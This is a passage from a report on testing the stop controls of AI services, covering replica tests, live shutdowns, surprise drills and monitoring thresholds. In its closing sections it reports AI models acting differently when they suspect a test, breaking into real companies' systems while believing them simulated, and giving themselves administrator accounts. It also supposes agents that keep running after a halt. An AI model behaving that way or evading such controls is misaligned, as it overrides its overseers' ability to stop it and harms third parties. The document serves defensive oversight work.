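Logs often travel over the same network that the responders have just cut. They need a separate route out, preferably one that carries data in only one direction, or enough local storage to hold them until someone collects them. To test whether the logs are useful, the team can give them to investigators who didn't watch the test and ask what a particular agent did in the ten minutes before and after the cut. The investigators should also check that the agents are still running. If an agent crashes when it loses its tools, its memory is lost too, and the team has in effect halted it.

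The test should include reconnection, because an email that an agent wrote during the isolation may wait in a queue and go out as soon as somebody restores the network. A team that ends the test once the outside server stops receiving traffic will miss that email.

### Partial-stroke testing

Chemical plants have long had a similar problem with their emergency shutdown valves. Such a valve stays open for months or years and then has to close at once. *Partial Stroke Tests*, by Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues, explains that dirt and corrosion can make it stick. Closing the valve fully to check it normally means stopping the plant, so a partial-stroke test moves it only part of the way. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives 15% or 20% of the valve's travel as examples, which is enough to show whether it is stuck without disturbing production.

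Rausand and Lundteigen show how to estimate the share of dangerous hidden faults that the test finds. They weight each kind of fault using failure records and expert judgement, then multiply that weight by the chance that a partial movement would reveal the fault.

| Fault | Share of hidden faults | Chance of revealing it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
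| Starts but doesn't close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 64.8%. Rausand and Lundteigen multiply this by 0.89, a score for how trustworthy the test's results are, which depends on factors such as whether the testers measured the valve's movement. This gives a coverage of about 58%.

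Nigri and colleagues get a similar figure from one manufacturer's records of 9,995 valves. Partial strokes found about 60% of the dangerous faults that the valves' built-in diagnostics had missed. Adding a full stroke raised the share to 70%, and a further full stroke under operating conditions raised it to 90%. The last test mostly caught leaks from valve seats scarred by chemicals. These percentages are uncertain because the total number of faults is an estimate based on assumptions about how many failures customers report and how many are dangerous.

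Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for AI stop controls, and a developer shouldn't apply the 60% figure to a replica test, because a partial-stroke test moves the real valve. Halting a replica is more like closing a second valve of the same make in a workshop, which can reveal a design fault but not rust on the installed valve. Similarly, a replica test can't reveal an expired password on the live service.

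The method of estimation does carry over. A team can list the ways a halt could fail, judge which ones the replica would reveal, and discount the result if the observers relied on the control panel. In *Testing and Maintenance*, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish tests that miss faults because planners limited their scope from tests that miss them because of the test conditions or careless execution. Replica tests usually have both weaknesses, and a developer is less likely to record the second.

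Some plants add partial-stroke tests while running full tests as often as before, which makes them safer. Others add them so that they can delay full tests and save money. Anyone judging a developer's programme of parallel tests should ask which of these it is doing, because faults that a partial test can't detect build up until the next full test. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, notes that the untested parts eventually account for most of the failure rate, however often the plant checks the rest.

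A test can also make a safeguard unavailable while it runs. Nigri and colleagues note that this happens to a valve even during a partial stroke, a test that moves it only partway. Similarly, if all of a developer's on-call staff are busy halting the replica, nobody is free to stop the live service, so somebody should stay with the live controls.

### How a copy gives a false pass

A replica can pass honestly while the live service would have failed.

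| Missing from the copy | What the testers record | What could happen on the live service |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | The order reaches 200 agents within seconds | The management software is too busy to accept the order |
| Forgotten dependencies | Everything on the list stops | A job that nobody listed starts the agents again |
| Real credentials | Every dummy token stops working | An account that an agent created for itself still works |
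| Partners' systems | The stand-in for the cloud partner obeys at once | The partner's engineer needs a manager's approval, and the manager is asleep |
| Staff under pressure | A prepared team finishes in eight minutes | The person on duty lacks a permission and checks everything twice |

Testers can narrow some of these gaps. To study the effect of load, they can time the halt with 50, 100 and 200 agents. A steady increase is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump with more agents, since OpenAI's December 2024 outage affected only clusters above a certain size. To find missing dependencies, an engineer who didn't build the service can build the replica from the written list alone, with no connection to the live network. Anything that breaks was relying on something missing from the list. This test catches what the service needs to run, but it can miss an unlisted job that only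 restarts things.

Staff can partly check credentials by exporting the permissions of the live accounts and the replica's accounts and comparing them, without using either set of accounts. The cloud partner can run a halt test on its own replica and send the records, though this is little evidence of how quickly it would act on a phone call at night.

The developer can partly recreate the pressure of a real emergency by picking the operator from the night rota instead of using the engineer who wrote the procedure. But the operator will still know that a wrong command on the replica does no harm, so the eight minutes in the table are closer to the shortest time a live halt could take than to a typical one.

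## Full-interruption tests: stopping the live service

A copy of the service lacks the live service's forgotten accounts, cloud partners and users. To find out whether its stop controls work with all of these present, a developer has to switch off a live model when nothing is wrong with it. Engineers at Google and Facebook have deliberately broken their own live systems for years, and software companies often switch off an old service for an hour or a day before retiring it. But the Chernobyl disaster began with a safety test, and Facebook once disconnected itself from the internet during routine maintenance, so a developer has good reason to ask whether it should run a live shutdown test at all.

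### The arguments for and against

A service that is never stopped becomes harder to stop, because customers come to rely on it, sometimes in places where a failure could hurt someone. The executive who would have to order a stop then has more reason to hesitate. Regular short stops work against this, because a customer who loses the model for ten minutes every quarter will probably arrange a fallback. The test therefore makes a real stop less disruptive, as well as measuring whether the developer can carry one out. Supporters can also argue that a planned stop exposes faults when engineers are ready to deal with them. Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter of its handbook on running large systems, asks whether readers would prefer a failure at 2 am on a Saturday or one with their best engineers watching.

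One objection to full-interruption tests is that the people who would lose the service didn't agree to take part. The harm to them is certain, while the emergency is hypothetical, and among a billion users even a rare kind of harm will happen to somebody. The service may also fail to restart as planned. The developer may learn less than it hopes, because a scheduled stop of a well-behaved model doesn't test how quickly staff recognise a problem, which was the slow part of several real shutdowns. Customers who tire of interruptions may move to a competitor that never runs such tests, which could be bad for safety as well as revenue.

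These objections are strong against starting with a global stop, but much weaker against starting with a small one. A developer can halt an internal agent without affecting customers. Since internal agents often have the widest access, testing them live is also likely to teach the most for the disruption it causes. Whether to run a live test on the public service depends on how well the developer can limit it, and other companies' experience gives some idea of how hard that is.

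### Google's drills and planned outages

Google's reliability engineers founded the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*, a chapter from a book on deliberately causing failures. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes an annual drill, lasting several days, in which hundreds of staff cause failures in live systems and stop key experts and leaders from helping. The drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue.

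The programme started with small tests that were safe and sometimes not very useful. The first large test took down the servers that stored Google's source code. A later drill simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Some teams got round the outage by moving their services to their own desktop machines, so the testers disconnected the headquarters too. The loss of the data centre had also broken the login systems in ways few people expected. Most teams could no longer get into their workstations, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

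Many of the failures involved people and procedures rather than machines. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than a hundred people found the plan, but the conference line could hold only forty. A system for tracking approvals switched to its standby successfully, but everyone who could approve requests or change the list of approvers was in Mountain View and unreachable. An AI developer could have the same problem if the chief executive and both deputies named on its sheet of decision rights work in one building.

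Chubby, an internal Google service that stops two programs from changing the same thing at the same time, failed so rarely that other teams wrote software that assumed it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too. Engineers therefore began to take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than its target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on the reliability they experience, whatever the company has promised them.

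Google did something similar with servers it had meant only for testing. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, explain that the support team had up to 48 hours before it had to consider fixing them. Experimental services that relied on the servers gradually became critical anyway, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. Every quarter since then, the owners have sent a warning and blocked everything on the servers except a short list of exempt services. The block lasts several hours, but the owners can lift it quickly if it causes a major problem. Afterwards they have a list of the services that shouldn't have been there, and they help move them.

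A developer that switches off one live model for ten minutes learns which of its own systems, and which customers, can't operate without it. That list would be the most valuable result of the test. Traffic logs give only part of this information, because they show who calls the model but not what happens when a caller gets no answer.

### Facebook's weekly drains

*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes software that Facebook used to move, or "drain", all traffic out of a data centre. Engineers ran several live drain tests a week at different times of day, including peak hours. Every quarter they also ran a harder "storm" test that isolated a data centre from the rest of the network.

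Facebook's first drain tests covered only web servers, took more than ten hours and were interrupted many times. After years of practice, the company could drain hundreds of services automatically. In one real emergency, its engineers moved ordinary web traffic out in 10 minutes, all user-facing traffic in 40, and all internal traffic in 110. Draining the services one at a time would have taken about six times as long.

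Maelstrom breaks a drain into tasks, each with one check that it is safe to start and another that it has finished, such as whether traffic has reached zero. If a check fails, the drain pauses until a person steps in. Maelstrom also alerts operators when a task takes longer than three-quarters of its earlier runs. A developer could build a halt the same way, with a separate check on each deployment route, but would want the halt to continue on the other routes while someone investigated a stuck one.

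The engineers initially hoped to automate the process completely. They gave up because encoding human judgement made the software far too complicated, and they let operators skip or override steps instead. They also found that before regular testing began, their emergency tools had gone out of date between disasters.

This is strong evidence that a large company can interrupt live systems every week without upsetting its users, but only weak evidence about halting. In a drain test, another data centre takes over the work, and Veeraraghavan and colleagues treat any effect that users notice as a fault. A drain test is therefore a good model for a rollback. A halt, however, has failed if the work moves elsewhere, and users will notice a successful one.

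### Planned outages before a retirement

Before software companies retire an old interface, they switch it off briefly while it is still live to alert anyone using it, a practice engineers call a brownout. GitHub's *Deprecating password authentication* (2020) explains that the aim is to set off alarms in customers' systems, so that customers find the programs they forgot to update. GitHub scheduled two three-hour outages on one day in September 2020 and two more in October, then turned password logins off for good in November.

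Companies chose the lengths of these outages partly by trial and error. GitHub (2018) planned to suspend another feature for a week, but decided this would be too disruptive and started with a few hours. It scheduled outages of one, eight and 24 hours over three weeks for an interface it retired in 2024. GitHub (2022) scheduled a 12-hour outage for 1 March 2022 and a 24-hour one a week later, but paused the whole retirement on 4 March. Atlassian's *Deprecation notice* (2026) announced a series of outages over seven weeks for an old kind of password on Bitbucket, its code-hosting service.

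GitHub has already used this method on an AI service, GitHub Models, which let customers call many companies' models. GitHub (2026) announced short interruptions to the service on 16 and 23 July and retired it on 30 July. Willison learned of the retirement only on 9 August, when one of his automated jobs failed (*GitHub Models is now retired*, 2026). The error message wrongly described a temporary outage.

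AI developers could run a full-interruption test on a model that is about to be retired, with little disruption to customers. Developers retire models often, and customers expect it. Microsoft promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a generally available OpenAI model from its cloud. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a notice dated 20 July 2026 for older audio and transcription models, which leave the API on 20 January 2027. During the notice period, a developer could switch the old model off for an hour, using its emergency controls and on-call staff instead of the usual retirement procedure. It would learn how long a live halt takes on every route to the model, including those through cloud partners, and customers would lose only access they had to give up anyway. The test's weakness is that a model near retirement carries less traffic than a new one and probably runs fewer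 agents.

### When the test causes the disaster

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power essential equipment if the plant lost its outside electricity supply. The test plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts of heat. Its power had fallen much lower, the operators couldn't bring it back to that level, and they began the test at 200 megawatts.

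In 1992 the nuclear safety advisers of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, revised their account of the Chernobyl accident. No rule had forbidden sustained operation below 700 megawatts, contrary to their earlier report. They thought the operators' worst mistake was to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one intended. No independent safety body had examined that condition. They concluded that when a test plan turns out not to work, the test should stop while people properly evaluate any change to it.

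The emergency stop probably made the accident worse. To shut the reactor down, operators lowered neutron-absorbing rods into the core. But the graphite sections at the rods' lower ends went in first and displaced water, which could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. Staff at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the effect in 1983, and the chief designer had told the other plants about it, but nobody corrected it. Apparently, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

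The comparison has limits, since a language model can't explode. But an AI stop control could also do harm in conditions its designers never tried, for example by cutting off thousands of agents in the middle of changes to a shared database. The operators had also disabled the emergency cooling system for the test, with permission, and then ran the reactor for about eleven hours without it. The advisers don't think this affected the accident, but they took it as a sign that the staff treated safety systems lightly. An AI developer's staff will be tempted to silence alarms that a drill would set off. If they do, the alarms should come back on automatically at a fixed time.

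Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with a command meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected all of them (Facebook, 2021). The company had a tool to catch such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew from the network. When Communications of the ACM asked for details of the command and the bug, a spokesman referred it back to the company's published account, so outsiders can't judge whether a second engineer would have noticed the mistake.

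The engineers then found that they had lost both normal and emergency access to the data centres, along with many of the tools they used to investigate outages. They had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. The servers were working the whole time but could not be reached from the internet. For an AI developer trying to isolate its systems, the worst outcome would be a similar failure that left agents running inside a network no engineer could reach.

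Facebook's storm drills helped with the recovery. Engineers knew from practice that a sudden return of traffic could cause new crashes, so they brought services back gradually, without another major failure. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone, so the drills had not prepared them for getting into the buildings.

Google's *Emergency Response* describes two smaller accidents that are closer to stopping an AI system. In one drill, engineers blocked access to a single test database out of about a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test and tried to reverse the change, but the reversal failed because they had never tested it. They restored access by another method within an hour.

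The other accident happened during routine testing of software that takes servers out of use. Somebody sent two requests to shut down the same small site. On the second, the software received an empty list of machines, took it to mean every machine of that type in the world, and began wiping their disks. Larger sites took over the traffic within an hour, but engineers needed three days to restore most of the lost capacity. A command to stop 1% of an AI service could go wrong in the same way. The shutdown tool should therefore show how many copies it is about to stop, reject an empty list, and refuse to exceed a limit the planners set beforehand.

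### Rules for a live stop

An engineer who didn't plan the test should review it, and then the executive who would order a real stop should approve it. The approval should fit on a page and state what will stop, for how long, roughly how many people will lose service, and who may restart it. If the executive refuses because a ten-minute outage would cost too much, that suggests the developer may not get a prompt decision in an emergency.

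The same page should list the criteria for calling off the test. For instance, the team ends the test if an exempt customer loses access, errors rise outside the part being stopped, the monitoring fails, a real incident begins elsewhere, or conditions at the start differ from the plan. Under the last criterion, the Chernobyl operators would have had to stop their test. Anyone on the test team should be able to call off the test under any of these criteria, as Grance and colleagues recommend for disaster-recovery tests.

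In a stop test, however, "call it off" can mean either restoring the service or keeping it stopped. If a hospital loses access to its records, the team should restore the service at once. If an agent keeps running after its credentials should have stopped working, the team should keep the stop in place while it investigates, because restoring everything would also restore whatever helped the agent keep running. The planners need a separate word for each order, and the exempt customers' fallbacks have to last long enough for the investigation.

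Google now requires thorough tests of the recovery process before any drill on this scale. In one drain test at Facebook, engineers restored web traffic before a service it relied on, and errors continued for more than five hours until an operator found the cause. In a real incident there, a storage system that had fallen behind began catching up at ten times its normal speed and crowded other services off the network. AI agents that all resume at once could similarly overload the tools they call.

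Finally, the team must be able to send commands without relying on the systems it is stopping. Google keeps secure rooms with backup access to its live systems, although engineers who used them in one emergency weren't familiar enough with the tools. Facebook's engineers kept a minimal version of Maelstrom that they could run from any development server. At an AI developer, the danger may be that staff rely on its models to search logs and write commands. Before a live stop, somebody should restart a small service while those models and the usual login system are unavailable.

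An intruder could also use a spare access path, and OpenAI's models gave themselves administrator accounts during the Hugging Face incident. Facebook considered its strict security worth a slower recovery. A developer that worries about its own agents has more reason to make the same trade-off, and could keep the spare credentials on paper in a safe, where an agent can't read them.

### A sequence of growing tests

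Both companies started with much smaller tests than the ones they became known for. An AI developer could expand its tests in five steps.

| What stops | For how long | What the test can reveal | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internal tool, such as a coding agent | An hour | Forgotten jobs and credentials, and staff who can't work without it | The team accounts for every agent |
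| One small region | Ten minutes | Whether agents or requests move to another region, and how customers' programs retry | Nothing changes outside the region |
| One deployment route, such as a cloud partner | Ten minutes | How fast another company acts on the request | The partner's own records confirm the stop |
| One model on every route | A few minutes | Whether the fallback model can carry the full load | The fallback holds, and exempt customers notice nothing |
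| Every model on every route, including internal use | A few minutes | Whether staff can communicate, verify the stop and restart without any of their own models | Repeat only after large changes |

During a regional test, the software that distributes requests will reroute them to other regions, as Facebook's does in a drain. This is harmless for a rollback, but for a halt, engineers have to block the rerouting first and then check that it stayed blocked. A developer that can't separate its regions could instead stop service to a random 1% of accounts, although this wouldn't test any equipment that serves a whole region.

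A developer should keep running each test after starting the next one, since a new model or a new partner can break a control that worked last month. The internal test could easily run every week. The last step is much harder to justify, and a developer should attempt it only after the other tests have gone well several times, with public notice and at a quiet hour. Some developers should never attempt it, because they can't exempt customers whose safety depends on the model. They can still make an honest claim about their stop controls if they say which step they reached.

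### What ten minutes costs

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each sends 20 requests a week, an assumed figure, a full stop of ten minutes interrupts about 24 million of them, since a week has 10,080 minutes:

1.2 billion × 20 ÷ 10,080 × 10 ≈ 24 million requests

A stop that affects 1% of users interrupts about 240,000 requests. Suppose that one request in a million comes from someone who would suffer serious harm from a ten-minute delay. A full stop would then affect about 24 such people, while the 1% test would affect about one person every four tests. Nobody knows the true rate, and one reason to start with the 1% test is to estimate it while interrupting fewer people.

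The full stop also disrupts service for longer than the planned ten minutes. Facebook drained a data centre of web traffic in 10 minutes but took 50 to bring the traffic back, to avoid overloading systems that had been idle. Other data centres served Facebook's users in the meantime, but after a global AI stop there is nowhere else to send people. If the service returned at a steady rate over 50 minutes, users would lose the equivalent of another 25 minutes of service, raising the total to about 83 million lost requests.

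The test would fit within an ordinary reliability target. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter, and the test would use 35 of them. At the same assumed rate of use, a failure as long as OpenAI's outage of December 2024 would interrupt about 630 million requests. Four full stops a year would interrupt about 660 million over two years, so preventing one such outage in that time would almost offset the requests they interrupt. This comparison leaves out the main benefit, which is being able to stop an agent that is doing damage. It also counts all requests equally, although an interruption would harm some people far more than others.

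### Customers who depend on the model

Some users can't safely lose the service even for a few minutes. They might include a hospital ward that uses agents to prepare medication lists, an emergency dispatcher, a disabled person who communicates through the model, or someone talking to it in a crisis. The developer can identify the first two from their contracts, but the others' accounts may look like any other. As a partial remedy, the developer can stop agents at once but let ordinary chat users finish conversations already in progress. The delay makes the test less complete, so the developer should record it as an exception.

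Google's rule for exemptions is worth copying. A team can exempt a service it knows won't survive a drill, but Krishnan explains that the service then counts as having failed. If an AI developer also counted each exemption as a failure, every exempt customer would need a plan for getting off the exemption list, and the length of the list would show how much of the service the developer was unwilling to stop.

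Notice reduces the harm but doesn't reach everyone, as Willison's failed job shows. Email goes to whoever opened the account, who may have left the company. GitHub has also put retirement notices in its interface's responses to customers' programs, where a monitoring tool might pick them up. The error that customers get during the stop matters too. In 2022 GitHub planned to return a "client error", which means that the request was at fault. Many programs retry after a "server busy" error but give up after a client error, so this choice can prevent a surge of retries. The error message should give the time at which the service will return, and it should change if the stop becomes permanent.

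A customer's fallback to another model may hide the stop. Databricks, a company that hosts other developers' models, announced that from 19 November 2026 it would redirect requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same price. This is convenient when a model is retired, but in a test it would keep customers' applications running and leave them unaware that they depended on the older model. In a real emergency, it could also keep a misbehaving agent running. The developer should ask each host what its software does when a model disappears, then check the answer during the test.

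Customers have their own reasons to prepare. After the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that blunt restrictions can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". Users who lose a well-monitored model may switch to an unmonitored one. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, lists three bills introduced in Congress between July and September 2026 on controlling or shutting down AI systems, and urges organisations to plan for a shutdown. An announced ten-minute stop would give customers a deadline for testing their fallback.

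Users may reject a fallback even if it works well. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The service never went down, and GPT-5 was the better model by most technical measures, but many users were furious. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its personality and described its removal as a loss. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing the older models so suddenly had been a mistake. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, developers could still reach it through the API, according to *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

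OpenAI had no safety reason to keep GPT-4o switched off in August 2025, so restoring it after users complained did no obvious harm. If it had withdrawn the model because of a dangerous fault, users would have made the same complaints, and staff would have had to resist them for weeks. A ten-minute test can't show whether staff would hold out that long, because angry users know the model will be back within minutes.

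## Unannounced and red-team drills

Unannounced shutdown tests come closer to emergency conditions than planned ones, in which the developer chooses the operators, checks their permissions and tells them when to start. In an emergency, whoever is on call has to do the work. Purdue University recommends unannounced tests once a team has practised with announced ones.

A surprise drill at 3 am tests whether the alert reaches someone who can respond. It may go to an engineer who left last month, or to a phone that silences unknown numbers. The drill also tests the night shift, who may never have used the stop controls. Most importantly, it tests whether anyone is willing to stop the system. In an announced drill, participants know that the organisers expect a stop and that it will do no harm. An engineer who believes the alert is real has to risk cutting off customers for nothing and having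 to explain it to colleagues.

### How European banks test in secret

Banks in the European Union already run secret tests on live systems. In these threat-led penetration tests, a red team attacks a bank with the methods of criminals or foreign states that might target it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to run them. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), makes the tests compulsory for many large banks, stock exchanges and other important financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

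The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, don't know about the test. It is known only to the testers, the firm that supplies the scenarios, the public authority that oversees the test, the bank's management body, and a small control team of staff who run it. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew of a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The control team has to know whenever somebody detects the attack, so that it can keep the response from escalating too far.

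An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. The leader of the control team picks at least three, and no more than one may be based on an invented threat. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the defences further in.

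After the attack ends, the leader of the control team tells the blue team about it. The testers submit their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the blue team submits its own within ten. Within the same ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together. They also explore weaknesses the test revealed and questions it couldn't answer, which is called purple teaming. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan that lists the cause of each weakness and the staff responsible for fixing it. The ECB says the test doesn't result in a pass or a fail.

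An AI developer could copy much of this. The leg-up is especially useful because, if monitoring hasn't noticed a planted problem after two hours, someone can raise the alarm by hand, record that detection failed, and still test the response. The blue team's own report is also worth copying, because logs may show that an engineer waited twelve minutes but not that she was looking for a phone number.

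The timetable is too slow for an AI developer, however. A bank's test can take about a year, with up to six months to define the scope, about four weeks to gather intelligence, 12 for the attack and ten for the replay, and the ECB normally leaves three years between tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. A developer therefore needs short drills several times a year and an occasional longer red-team test. Axios reports that in one such longer test, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

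The European tests also provide little evidence about whether an organisation can shut down its own systems. Testers are not allowed to intentionally disrupt a bank's critical functions, and the control team would probably step in before the defenders switched off payments to get rid of an intruder. The rules are a good model for keeping a test secret and learning from it, but an AI developer would need to add an actual shutdown to the test.

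### Setting up the drill

The developer's exercise controllers correspond to a bank's control team. They are the few people who know that a drill is a drill and can end it. Three may be enough for a drill that lasts an hour: one to lead it, one to watch the live systems, and one to whom staff would refer serious decisions. In the invented service with 2,000 agents, the third could be the deputy whom the incident lead would ring before withdrawing the model. A deputy who didn't know about the drill might alert the hospitals or the police. The ECB (2025) also makes a bank's control team responsible for keeping any effect on the business within limits the bank has accepted.

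The controllers need written authorisation from an executive who could order a real stop. The authorisation should list the systems involved, the range of possible dates, the widest stop that responders may carry out, and the people who can end the drill. It should also include a guarantee that nobody will be penalised for stopping something that turned out to be harmless. All on-call staff should know that surprise drills happen, but not when.

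The simplest way to begin is with a planted alarm, a false alert backed by a few invented log entries. This tests whether the pager works and what responders decide first, without touching the live system, but an engineer who looks beyond the logs will find nothing there. A scripted agent gives responders something to stop. It is an ordinary program, with no language model, that runs under an agent's name and works through a fixed list of harmless actions, such as opening a decoy password file, contacting a server that the controllers own, and starting a second copy of itself. If the responders declare success after stopping only the first copy, the controllers will know they didn't check properly.

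The scripted agent needs its own limits. The European Commission lists "scope and date kill switches" among the measures that testers must take. For a developer, this could mean that the agent runs only on an agreed list of machines and shuts itself down at a fixed time, even if the controllers have lost contact with it. The agent should have no access to customers' data.

To tell the drill from a real emergency, the controllers keep a list of everything they have planted, with times and identifying marks. If responders report something that isn't on the list, the controllers treat it as real and end the drill. The responders don't see the list and should treat every alert as real. A controller who ends the drill gives a code phrase, which the responders check against the one in a sealed envelope. Without this check, an intruder could phone the on-call engineer and say the alarm was an exercise.

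The drill normally ends when the responders have confirmed the stop and searched for anything left running, or when the agreed time runs out. It ends early if a real incident begins or a customer suffers an interruption the authorisation didn't cover. A controller may also have to intervene if responders go further than planned. For example, if the incident lead persuades the deputy to withdraw the whole model, the controllers can let the order reach the engineer, note the time, and stop her just before she runs the command. This tests the decision with almost no disruption to customers, but it doesn't test whether the command works.

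### Drilling a 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule suits this kind of drill because it sets a deadline and a standard of proof. The activity may continue past the deadline only if responders can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. Controllers can plant alarms that call for different responses.

| Planted alarm | What responders can find out | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
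| A scripted agent opens a decoy password file and contacts an unknown server | No innocent explanation | Pause within 30 minutes |
| An alert that a harmless software update could cause | Proof that the update caused it, if they look in the right place | Clear the alert and record the proof |
| Unusual traffic from an approved hacking test | Where it comes from, but not whether the test has stayed within its limits | Pause within 30 minutes |
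| A scripted agent misbehaves, and the first person on call doesn't answer | The same as in the first case, but with less time | The next person takes over and pauses, or software does |

The alarm about the hacking test recreates the situation of 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's responders correctly identified the source but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to be stopped. A team under pressure can easily mistake a real alert for a false alarm because it knows the source. To simulate the unanswered page, the controllers can tell the first person on call about the drill beforehand. A drill like this would also show whether the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is building works at night.

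A half-hour limit leaves little time to investigate. If the page goes out at 3:00 am and the engineer acknowledges it at 3:09 and logs in at 3:17, she has 13 minutes left. If she hasn't found proof by 3:30, she should pause the activity, even if she thinks another ten minutes would be enough to find it. The timekeeper should record each of these times, along with when she gives the order to pause and when someone confirms that the activity has stopped. If she gives the order at 3:30 and it takes effect at 3:50, the agents will have kept running for 50 minutes after the page.

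The record should also include the evidence responders used to clear an alert. "It looked like the usual test traffic" isn't conclusive, but a log that links every connection to an approved task might be. OpenAI lets responders end the experiment as soon as they are paged, so a team that always waits until the half hour is nearly up is following the rule but may be missing its purpose.

### Missed alarms and needless stops

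Wider monitoring makes the rule more useful but more tiring to follow, because it should catch more problems and will probably also produce more false alarms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The developer has to choose how suspicious an event must look before it wakes somebody.

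Suppose a service has ten real problems a month and 2,000 harmless events that look a little odd. On a sensitive setting, the monitoring pages someone for nine of the problems and 200 of the harmless events. On a less sensitive setting, it pages someone for six of the problems and 20 of the harmless events. Responders clear 80% of the false alarms within 30 minutes and pause the activity that triggered the rest. For now, assume that they never clear a real problem by mistake.

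| Each month | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pages for real problems | 9 | 6 |
| Pages for harmless events | 200 | 20 |
| Needless pauses | 40 | 4 |
| Real problems missed | 1 | 4 |

The sensitive setting catches three more problems but causes 36 more needless pauses, or 12 for each extra problem caught. It is worthwhile if a missed problem does more harm than 12 needless pauses, which is probably true of an agent that can move money but perhaps not of one that sorts invoices. If better tools for investigating alerts let responders clear 90% of the false alarms in time, the sensitive setting would cause 20 needless pauses a month instead of 40.

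But 209 pages a month is about seven a day, nearly all of them false alarms. People who receive that many will start to clear them without looking closely. If they wrongly clear three of the nine real ones, the sensitive setting stops only six problems, the same number that the less sensitive setting stops with 26 pages.

Planted alarms can reveal this kind of carelessness, since the controllers know the right answer. Ordinary records can't show how often staff clear a real problem by mistake, because nobody knows about the mistake until the damage appears. They do show needless pauses, as long as someone goes back to check what caused each alert. A developer should report both figures together, because a team could catch every planted problem by pausing everything, or avoid all needless pauses by ignoring every alert.

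### Whether the model can play itself

A scripted agent can do only what its author thought of, whereas a human tester typing commands through an agent's account can improvise, trying a second route when responders block the first. Testers could also use the model itself, in a staged situation where it has a reason to keep working after an order to stop, but models often recognise tests, which may make this less realistic than it seems.

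In pre-release testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one evaluation whether it might be in a test. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

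A model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, provide a more direct measure of the effect on behaviour. In these audits, 43% of transcripts received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

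Models also make the opposite mistake and treat reality as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations that recreated the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

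A model that obeys an order to stop during a drill may do so because it suspects a test, so its obedience is weak evidence of how it would behave in an emergency. Resistance is a serious warning even if the model reasons that "this is only a test" and nothing is at stake, because a model can mistake a real emergency for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

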